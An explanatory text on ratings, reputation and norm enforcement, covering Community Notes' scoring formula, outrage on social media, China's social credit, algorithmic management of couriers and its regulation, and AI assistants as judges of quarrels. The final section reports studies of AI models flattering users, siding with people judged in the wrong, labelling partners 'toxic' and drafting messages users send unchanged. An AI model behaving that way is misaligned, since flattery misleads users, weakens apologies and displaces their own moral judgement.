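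Hannák and colleagues (2017) found that ratings on the freelance sites TaskRabbit and Fiverr were correlated with workers' perceived race and gender. Changing the rating scale may help. Botelho and colleagues (2025) found that the racial gap in ratings on a home-repair platform disappeared after the platform replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A mildly prejudiced customer might give four stars instead of five, but would probably still give a thumbs up for a good repair.

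Ratings can also protect people from prejudice. In field experiments on Airbnb, hosts accepted 47.9% of requests from guests with white-sounding names and no reviews, but only 28.8% of requests from similar guests with African American-sounding names. When the guests had one positive review, hosts accepted 56.2% and 58.1% of requests, respectively. The hosts who discriminated were ordinary people making their own decisions, so a system without scores wouldn't necessarily have been fairer.

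### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In an ordinary average, a large group can outvote a small one. X designed its fact-checking system, Community Notes, to prevent this. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it highly.

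The software predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ (mu) is the general average.
- i_u is how generous the rater usually is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is, apart from anyone's viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

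The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, by finding values that predict those ratings well. The values of f_u closely match raters' political leanings, although nobody labels the raters as left-wing or right-wing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of raters are on the left (f_u = −1) and 20% are on the right (f_u = 1). All raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.2.

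| | Note that only the left likes | Note that both sides like |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the left | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating from the right | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness (i_n) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The two notes have the same average rating, but the formula attributes much of the first note's support to its viewpoint. To appear on X, a note currently needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). It must also pass several other checks. The first note would fail, and the second could pass.

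The software also treats a note with few ratings cautiously. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If its score would eventually settle at *r* with unlimited ratings, then after *k* real ratings it passes the main threshold when:

r ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / k)

With 10 ratings, *r* has to be at least 0.76, but with 100 it needs to be only 0.44.

Most notes never appear. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give a global publication rate of 10.85%, using data from June 2026. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which covers notes from November 2022 to July 2024, 30.2% of the notes that X displayed later disappeared as their status changed. Campaigns can contribute to these disappearances. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with over 160,000 subscribers, whose owner asked them to rate a note as unhelpful.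 The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though other raters might have turned against it anyway.

The formula accounts for only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a version with two dimensions. The first matched left and right, and they interpreted the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But the formula treats two conservatives who disagree about whether to trust health officials as having the same viewpoint, so their agreement on a vaccine note adds little to its score.

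Meta's *Community Notes*, which describes a similar system, says that the community decides what gets written and rated. That is true of individual notes, but on both platforms the company chooses the software that turns ratings into a decision.

### AI writes the notes and people rate them

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, while people continued to rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these programs, which the researchers' own company, SpaceXAI, runs. In June 2026 the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note by a human and 30% had none by an AI, so humans and AI each covered many posts that the other missed.

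In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI program, which wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes on average, though by less on the right. Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had higher helpfulness scores.

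People's ratings therefore still determine which notes appear, but software increasingly selects the notes they rate. SpaceXAI's program estimates which posts are likely to receive a successful note, discards drafts it predicts raters will dislike, and sometimes deletes a note after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a note that might have gained support slowly can disappear after a few early raters reject it.

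Human attention could become scarce. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), notes that flagged a misleading post in 2025 had received an average of 83.5 ratings by October 2026, compared with 49.7 for those from 2026. Some of the difference arises because newer notes have had less time to collect ratings. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, in practice too few for X to display them.

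X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. An AI drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that revision improved the notes, but X displayed only 1.8% of them, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by humans alone. Half of the jointly written notes had five raters or fewer. About 5% of the volunteers' suggestions objected to using AI at all, and the AI rarely acted on these. A correction to one post can't address an objection to the whole system, so X would need another way to record such objections if it wanted to respond.

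### Outrage that earns likes

A like is a small social reward. Social media platforms show everyone how many likes a post has, and many use that number to help decide which posts to promote. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether these rewards teach people to express more outrage. They trained software to recognise outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users.

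Twitter users were more likely to express outrage after an outraged tweet of theirs got more likes and shares than usual, though the effect was modest. Getting twice their usual number of likes and shares was followed by about 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Many things can affect both a tweet's popularity and its author's mood, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated social network. Participants learned to choose outraged posts when those earned more likes.

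Users also adapted to how much outrage their contacts expressed. Those with politically moderate contacts responded most to likes, according to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. In more extreme networks, people could see from other posts that outrage was normal, so they relied less on likes.

Readers may then overestimate how angry other people are. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing a tweet, and found that readers thought the users were angrier than they had reported. A norm of condemning opponents could spread this way even if few people felt strongly about it. Similarly, wine tasters in Willer and colleagues' experiment criticised a dissenter whose view they shared.

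A like count doesn't show whether a post's thousand likes came from people on one side or from people who usually disagree with each other. Community Notes uses a formula that tries to avoid this weakness. Platforms could use a similar formula to decide which posts to promote, but angry posts may keep people on the site longer, which would give the company a financial reason not to.

### Social credit in China

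The Chinese central government's 2014 plan for a social credit system covered a loose collection of projects, many concerned with whether companies obeyed regulations. Foreign reports have often described the system as a single score that an algorithm gives every citizen, but no such national score exists.

The best-known national sanction is a blacklist of people who fail to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt. Courts decide who goes on the list. People on it can't buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains, and they can get off it by complying with the judgment.

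Some local governments tried scoring residents. In the city of Rongcheng, adults started with 1,000 points. The journalist Simina Mistreanu reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2018 that they lost five points for a traffic ticket and earned 30 for a city-level award, such as one for heroism. Officials wrote the list of rewards and penalties, and applying it took simple arithmetic. One neighbourhood added its own penalties, including one for illegally spreading religion, so local participation didn't improve the scheme's treatment of minorities.

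An affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba launched Sesame Credit in 2015. It calculates scores with an algorithm, but it is a commercial service that people choose to join. Their scores can get them benefits such as renting a bicycle without a deposit.

Rongcheng's points mostly recorded what officials rewarded or punished, although they resembled a reputation. If residents stopped caring about an offence, the deduction would stay until officials removed it. Even so, 80% of the 2,209 people in an online survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, published in 2019, approved of social credit systems. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the government. In a later experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao, students became less supportive after learning how the authorities could use social credit for repression.

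### Context, reply and forgiveness

Customer ratings are closer to peer sanctions than Rongcheng's points are. If passengers stop minding when drivers chat to them, drivers who chat will get better ratings without the company changing a rule. Rating someone from home also takes less courage than confronting them face to face, as the people in Milgram's queues had to.

A rating leaves out the reason for a judgement. A guest may give three stars because the host was rude or because a storm cut off the electricity, and both ratings lower the average equally. Written reviews give readers some of this context. Software can also apply a judgement to cases that the raters never considered. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) describes a program that finds Bluesky posts to which existing notes from X might apply. In a test, 72.6% of its matches were correct, and the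 rest paired a note with a post it didn't fit.

Scores also make it harder to answer criticism or put things right. In Shasta County, the owner of a stray cow could apologise to the neighbour who phoned. Freelancers who saw only an average of several clients' private scores couldn't tell whom to apologise to. Anonymity protects critics from revenge, but it also prevents that conversation. Airbnb lets hosts explain themselves in a public reply to a review, but the reply doesn't change the star rating.

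Forgiveness depends on how the software treats old ratings. Someone with 19 five-star ratings and one one-star rating averages 4.8, and needs 60 more perfect ratings to reach 4.95. The freelance website reduced this problem by displaying a score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. A bad rating then drops out of the main score after six months, whether or not the freelancer has made amends. But a fixed time limit also covers people whose neighbours would never forgive them, like the Ju/'hoansi woman whose village shunned her until she died.

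## Software as supervisor at work

A freelancer with a bad average rating can lose some clients. If an employer's software also uses the rating to assign work and close accounts, someone can lose their whole income after a few bad weeks. Before companies had such software, supervisors and other workers did most of the watching and punishing, and the two groups often wanted different things.

### Two units a day

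In 1931 and 1932, researchers observed 14 men assembling telephone equipment in the "bank wiring room" at Western Electric's Hawthorne works near Chicago. The men's pay depended partly on the group's total output, so the company expected them to push each other to work faster. Instead, they held each other to about two finished units a day, below the company's target. They called a man who did more a "rate-buster" and a man who did less a "chiseler", and punished both with ridicule and with "binging", a hard punch on the upper arm. They also condemned anyone who told a supervisor something that would get a colleague into trouble.

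*The Hawthorne defect* points out that these men's output didn't rise when researchers moved them to a special room, even though the Hawthorne studies gave their name to the idea that people work harder when researchers are studying them. Many of the men believed that if they produced more, the company would cut its rate per piece or lay some of them off. Their norm, which the company had no say in, protected slower workers at the company's expense.

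Peer pressure can also help the employer. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) used checkout records from a supermarket chain to see how cashiers' speed changed as colleagues came on and off shift. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009), the study covered 394 cashiers in six stores and found that adding one very fast cashier made the whole group about 1% faster.

Mas and Moretti found that supermarket cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, but not when they could see the fast colleague. The effect was small, but it cost the supermarket nothing. If the cashiers had been copying a good example, they should have sped up in both cases. They also responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with theirs. Mas and Moretti conclude that the cashiers felt social pressure, though checkout records can't show whether anyone frowned or complained.

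### Supervisors who bent the rules

The immediate supervisor in the bank wiring room knew that the men swapped jobs and misreported their daily output, and let them do it. But *The Real Hawthorne Effect* (Brannigan and Zwerman, 2001) reports that senior executives at Hawthorne almost suppressed the main account of the studies because of its claims about management in that room.

Supervisors often had good reasons to be lenient. In 1954 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner described an American gypsum plant where foremen let workers borrow tools, turn up late occasionally and relax when there was little to do. In return, workers made an effort when the plant needed it. They regarded the foremen's favours as part of the deal, though no contract mentioned them. A new manager then enforced the rules strictly, and Gouldner traced a later unofficial strike partly to the loss of these favours.

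A supervisor with this much freedom can be kind or unfair, like the officials who awarded Dutch student grants. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied new cashiers in French supermarkets, whose nearly random schedules put them under different managers on different days. Cashiers from ethnic minorities were absent more often and scanned more slowly on days with managers who had shown bias on a test of unconscious bias. Other cashiers did not do worse on those days. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers outperformed the others. The biased managers seem to have lowered minority cashiers' performance mainly by giving them less attention, so a record of these cashiers' average speed would have understated their ability.

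### One courier's week

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Suppose a delivery company gives each courier a score, using this invented formula:

score = 0.5 × share of deliveries on time + 0.3 × share of offers accepted + 0.2 × (customer rating / 5)

The company sends a warning if the score falls below 0.85 and closes the account if it falls below 0.80. A courier's week might go like this:

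1. The app offers an order and allows 25 minutes for it. The courier has a few seconds to accept.
2. The phone's location data show that the courier reached the restaurant promptly, waited 12 minutes for the food and delivered it 9 minutes late.
3. The software updates the score. The courier has delivered 16 of the last 20 orders on time, accepted 85% of offers and earned an average of 4.6 stars, which gives 0.84.
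4. The app sends an automatic warning.
5. The roads ice over, and the courier turns down the longest trips. Acceptance falls to 70% and the score to 0.79, so the software closes the account.

Restaurants caused three of the four late deliveries. A supervisor who knew this would have counted 19 of 20 deliveries as on time. The score would then have been 0.87 even after the icy week, and the courier wouldn't have received a warning. The software measured everything correctly, but nobody had set it up to check why the food was late.

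In a letter published by The Verge in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's software generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. One warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the software.

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on such systems and identified six ways employers use algorithms to control workers.

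| Type of control | Purpose | Example from courier work |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Directing | Hiding the customer's address until the courier accepts |
| Recommending | Directing | Suggesting a route or a busy area |
| Recording | Evaluating | Tracking the courier's location and speed |
| Rating | Evaluating | Combining punctuality and customers' stars into a score |
| Replacing | Disciplining | Closing the account and giving the work to someone else |
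| Rewarding | Disciplining | Letting couriers with high scores choose their shifts first |

A system that rewards workers can also punish them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on a system that the delivery company Deliveroo had used to decide which couriers could book shifts first. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how couriers who missed a booked shift lost access to good ones, even if they had been ill or on strike. The court found this discriminatory. Because the formula ignored the reason for an absence, it punished strikers whether or not Deliveroo intended it to.

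### How far it has spread

Surveys find that algorithmic management is common, but their estimates differ. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* describes a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to OECD's *AI and work*, 90% of American managers said their firm provided at least one of 15 tools, compared with 81% in France and 76% in Italy. Japan had a lower rate. In the United States, 76% of managers reported ten or more tools, whereas European firms most often had three to five.

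EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, collects other estimates. In one 2024 survey, algorithmic management affected 42.3% of workers in the EU, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. In another, the figure was 51.3%, and in a third survey, only 14.5% of firms used it. Some surveys cover workers and others cover firms, and their definitions of the term differ. The OECD's definition includes even ordinary shift-planning software.

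None of these figures measures how many people a computer could dismiss. EPRS finds that most current tools help managers rather than replace them, though the tools often make work more intense. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, criticises research on the subject, including the review by Kellogg and colleagues, for treating it as a contest between management and workers and neglecting how human managers negotiate the use of the software. A supervisor in an ordinary office or factory may still decide to ignore the software's score.

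Nearly two-thirds of managers in the OECD survey who used such tools worried about the tools' effects on workers, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). Their reasons included not knowing who was responsible for decisions and difficulty following the software's logic. But *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a paper on the same survey, reports that managers also thought the tools often improved their decisions.

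### Fairness and helping colleagues

Workers sometimes prefer to get their tasks from a machine. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where workers collected products from lists. A randomly chosen half got their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the rest got theirs from a person. Both groups' lists came from the same rule, but the workers who got theirs from the machine thought the assignments were fairer, by about one standard deviation, and worked 16% to 18% faster. Workers may have suspected the person of giving easy lists to friends.

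The experiment tested only how fair the assignments seemed, since they were equally fair in both groups. It also covered only task assignment, the first step of the courier's week. Someone who is happy to get a task from a machine might feel differently about getting a warning from one.

The French supermarket study gives a better reason to think software could be fairer in practice, because a program that assigns shifts doesn't avoid workers out of dislike. It could still pass on customers' prejudices if their ratings count towards workers' scores. Applying the same formula to everyone can also disadvantage people who are ill or disabled, as the Bologna ruling suggests.

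Software may also change how workers treat each other. Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2024) found that people were less motivated to help co-workers when an algorithm, rather than a human, did management tasks such as assigning and evaluating work. They think algorithmic management leads people to see their co-workers more as tools than as people.

A simpler reason is that helping takes time. Suppose a warehouse worker has to collect 100 items an hour and spends ten minutes showing a newcomer how the scanner works. At the usual pace, the worker will collect only 83 that hour. A supervisor who saw the lesson could excuse the shortfall, but software would have to record the help and give credit for it. If it doesn't, experienced workers may stop teaching newcomers, who would then have fewer chances to learn what their colleagues expect of each other. This problem comes from the choice of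 target, and a human supervisor who looked only at hourly totals would cause it too.

### Drivers who log off together

Couriers and drivers rarely work in the same room, so they can't enforce an output norm as the Hawthorne men did, but many use the same online forums. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) found Uber drivers in London and New York organising mass log-offs so that the app would detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares. In 2019 the television station WJLA filmed drivers at an airport near Washington switching off their apps together for a few minutes, waiting for fares to rise and then switching the apps back on.

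Drivers who log off together to raise fares need a norm against staying online, because any driver who does can take the next passenger without competition. The others can scold that driver in person at an airport, but this is much harder across a city, where nobody knows who stayed online. Uber has said that coordinated log-offs break its rules and that it has technical safeguards against them. Passengers also have reason to object, since they pay the higher fares.

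Couriers for the American company DoorDash tried something closer to the two-unit limit. A Facebook group called #DeclineNow urged them to refuse every order that paid less than $7, hoping that the software would then offer more. Refusing orders lowered a courier's acceptance rate, and DoorDash gave priority to couriers with high rates. Following the norm therefore meant giving up a reward from the company, which complaining on the forum did not require.

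Other workarounds set workers against each other. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees outside Whole Foods shops, apparently so that Amazon's software would register them as closest and offer them the next delivery. Drivers who waited in their cars lost work as a result, and some complained to Amazon.

Kellogg and colleagues call resistance to algorithmic control "algoactivism", which includes individual tricks, collective organising, lawsuits and public arguments about fairness. These examples show that peer norms can survive automated supervision and that workers can still enforce some of them. But the company can see the log-offs and refusals in its own data and can change the formula overnight, whereas the Hawthorne men could hide their real output as long as their supervisor cooperated.

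### When software closes the account

Uber's drivers had less success against automatic suspensions until they went to a regulator. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost €825 million for practices between 2018 and 2022. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human had made these decisions and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practices but appealed the fine.

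Mistaken suspensions appear to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of those workers. Roughly one respondent in seven had therefore wrongly lost access to work, though people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they thought were unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

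The Uber fine relied on the EU's general data protection law, which restricts important decisions made solely by software in any workplace. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 adds more specific rules for companies that organise work through apps. MindLounge summarises them:

- A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or to end the contract.
- Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the company must reply in writing within two weeks.
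- The company must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and assess the effects of those systems at least every two years.
- The company may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or predict whether they will join a union or a strike.

Many of these protections also cover people who are genuinely self-employed. A separate rule presumes that workers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

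The first rule could achieve little if the human simply approves whatever the software recommends. If software recommends closing 400 accounts a day and one person reviews them all in an eight-hour shift, that person has 72 seconds to decide on each worker's livelihood. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring companies to employ enough trained people with the authority to override the software, and by protecting those people from dismissal for doing so. In effect, it gives them a legal right to refuse an order, which is the kind of human check that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing.

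But reviewing cases one at a time leaves the formula unchanged. Two other provisions could help workers change it. Simet and Bacciarelli note that companies must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and must give workers a private channel to communicate and organise. There, scattered couriers could argue about what counts as a fair day's work without the company reading their messages.

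### Missed deadlines

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) also reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

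A law about platforms may not cover the subcontractor that formally employs a courier. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery and support banning it in the sector. The upper house of Germany's parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly.

The directive doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse, even if its software sets the same kind of targets. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for systems that evaluate workers in any workplace, but MindLounge reports that the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027.

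On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted its first convention on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with the United States against, according to Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*. Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms them, and for a review if they lose their pay or their account. Companies must ensure "appropriate human involvement", but unlike the EU directive, the convention doesn't require a human to make the initial decision. A suspended driver could therefore spend days without income before anyone looked at the case.

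The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after the first two do. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* questions why it should protect only platform workers when other workers face the same risks. Bot Populi objects that companies don't have to disclose the objectives built into their algorithms. The courier in the example could learn that the account was closed because of a score of 0.79, but not why the company chose to penalize couriers for turning down icy trips.

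## AI assistants as judges of everyday conduct

Workplace software evaluates people whether or not they ask it to, but assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually become involved in a dispute because one side consults them.

Suppose a woman cancels an hour before a friend's birthday dinner, and the friend calls her selfish, which is a peer sanction. The woman describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks who was wrong. If the answer is that she was, she may apologise, and the rebuke has worked. If the answer is that her friend overreacted, she may send an angry reply that the assistant wrote. People also consult assistants before punishing someone, for example to ask whether a neighbour's noise justifies a complaint. In both cases a person still notices the breach and imposes the sanction, but an assistant helps judge whether the sanction is deserved.

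The friend has no say in that conversation. She wouldn't have had one if the woman had asked her sister either, and the sister is unlikely to be neutral. But a sister may know that the woman often cancels, and may hear the friend's version later, while an assistant usually knows only what its user has typed.

### Whose side the models take

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Like an AI assistant, the strangers hear only one side, so their judgments are a fair comparison for the assistant's.

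For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 forum posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a reply quoted by The Decoder, called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

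The study also used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Among answers that took a clear side, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The typical model took a clear side in only about 885 of the 3,027 cases, so it usually neither approved nor disapproved of the person's conduct.

When a model's answer to a user differs from what most people think, the reason is unlikely to be that the model can't predict the common view. In 2025 Pontus Strimling and colleagues asked models to predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 everyday behaviours, such as reading in church. GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating better than any of the human participants did.

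ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark by some of the same researchers as the Reddit study, presented models with each side of a conflict in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. The woman and her friend could both consult the same assistant and feel vindicated. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had seven models assign blame in over 10,000 posts from the forum. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models often disagreed with one another, so the verdict can also depend on which assistant a person consults.

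A favourable verdict from such a model is weak evidence that the person was in the right. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that 30% of people who ask about a quarrel were in the wrong, and that a model clears 51% of them and 95% of the rest. Someone it clears still has a 19% chance of having been in the wrong.

Newer models probably flatter less. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic (excessively agreeable) replies to under 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for the model it replaced. Later that year, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions. Neither company tested its models on quarrels that people had already judged, so we can't tell from these results how far the 51% has fallen.

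### What agreement does to apologies

Cheng and colleagues also tested how such verdicts affect the people who receive them. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model the researchers had set up to be either agreeable or critical. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, after agreement than after criticism.

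| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

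The experiments had no control group that received neutral advice or no advice, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate how much the agreeable model discouraged apologies from how much the critical one encouraged them. If criticism caused much of the difference, an assistant that criticises users could strengthen the norm of apologising. It could also push people into apologies they don't owe, but the study didn't test this.

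In one experiment, half of the participants were told that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the supposed person more than the AI, but the reply influenced them equally in both cases. A flattering friend could presumably do as much harm as a flattering AI, but friends seem to flatter less and aren't available at all hours. Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the agreeable model, so a company that wants people to keep using its assistant has a reason to leave some flattery in.

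### Handing over the verdict

Experiments can't show how often people ask for such judgements. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for three ways a conversation might disempower its user: by distorting beliefs about reality, by replacing the user's moral judgements with the AI's, and by taking over actions that ought to express the user's values.

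The researchers rated the risk to moral judgement as moderate if the user regularly relied on Claude to decide what was right or wrong, and as severe if the user systematically left such judgements to Claude, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance". Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. At 100 million conversations a day, which the paper considers a conservative figure for a chatbot, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases a day. The researchers examined 7,883 moderate or severe cases, about 0.5% of the sample. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

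Claude most often judged the character of somebody in the user's life. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and in some conversations told users to leave them. Users asked for these verdicts with questions like "am I wrong?" and rarely disputed the answers. In other conversations Claude wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, which users seem to have sent unchanged. Some users regretted this at once and said things like "it wasn't me". Recipients would have taken the messages as evidence of what the sender felt and expected.

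The study measured a risk, and found no case in which a user demonstrably adopted a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values. It could detect such a case only if the user noticed the conflict and mentioned it in the same conversation. A Claude model also did the rating, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The study also doesn't show whether the verdicts were wrong. Some of those partners may well have been abusive, and a person whose friends and family excuse the abuse could badly need an outsider to call it abuse.

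Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper that proposed gradual disempowerment, connect their findings to that idea. They expect people to compete against teams of humans and assistants before competing against AI acting alone. If those teams are more productive but express their human members' values less faithfully, culture could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing the work. Everyday judgements could drift in a similar way, because people who consult the same model are all exposed to the same bias, whereas the biases of the relatives they might have asked instead would vary.

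### Advice as an excuse

People may treat someone more leniently if an assistant approved of what they did. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had participants choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Another 633 Americans then learned what each participant had chosen and which option the advice had favoured, and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, with each point taking three from the participant.

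| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Be selfish, from an AI | 4.33 |
| Be generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Be generous, from an AI | 6.03 |

In the experiment, selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth whether it came from a person or an AI, even though people held someone who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than someone who followed a person's. If assistants mostly approve of what their users want to do, users who mention that approval could be punished a little less. A friend who gave bad advice might lose some standing, but nobody can make an assistant feel ashamed. However, punishers in the experiment knew exactly what the advice had been, and in ordinary life they would often have only the offender's account of it.

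### The norm leakage hypothesis

Assistants might also affect norms in conversations that don't involve quarrels. Users can give them curt orders without causing offence. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues suggest that such habits carry over into how people treat each other, which they call "norm leakage". They suspect that sycophantic models make it worse by rewarding bluntness with instant agreement.

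This is a hypothesis that draws on other researchers' experiments. In one, all 1,261 participants dealt with the same GPT-4 model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI made more demands and afterwards judged a stranger's work more harshly. The difference in harshness was small. If one person from each group judged the same work, the one who knew they had used an AI would be harsher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In another experiment, people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish an unrelated human wrongdoer.

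These two results suggest different effects on norm enforcement, since one group became harsher and the other more tolerant. Both studies measured behaviour soon after a single encounter. Gu and colleagues mention a four-week study in which heavier users of AI socialised less with other people, but the study had no comparison group without AI, and lonely people may simply have used AI more. They also accept that some users could learn patience from a polite assistant, and that text messages were making people brusque long before chatbots did.

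### Whose standards an assistant applies

An AI assistant first learns what counts as good behaviour from a vast amount of human writing, including many examples of people judging each other. Its developer then trains it further, partly to follow a document describing how it should behave.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published in October, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This could be awkward in a quarrel, because only the woman who cancelled dinner can give the model instructions. Her friend depends on the model's honesty and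 its concern about harm.

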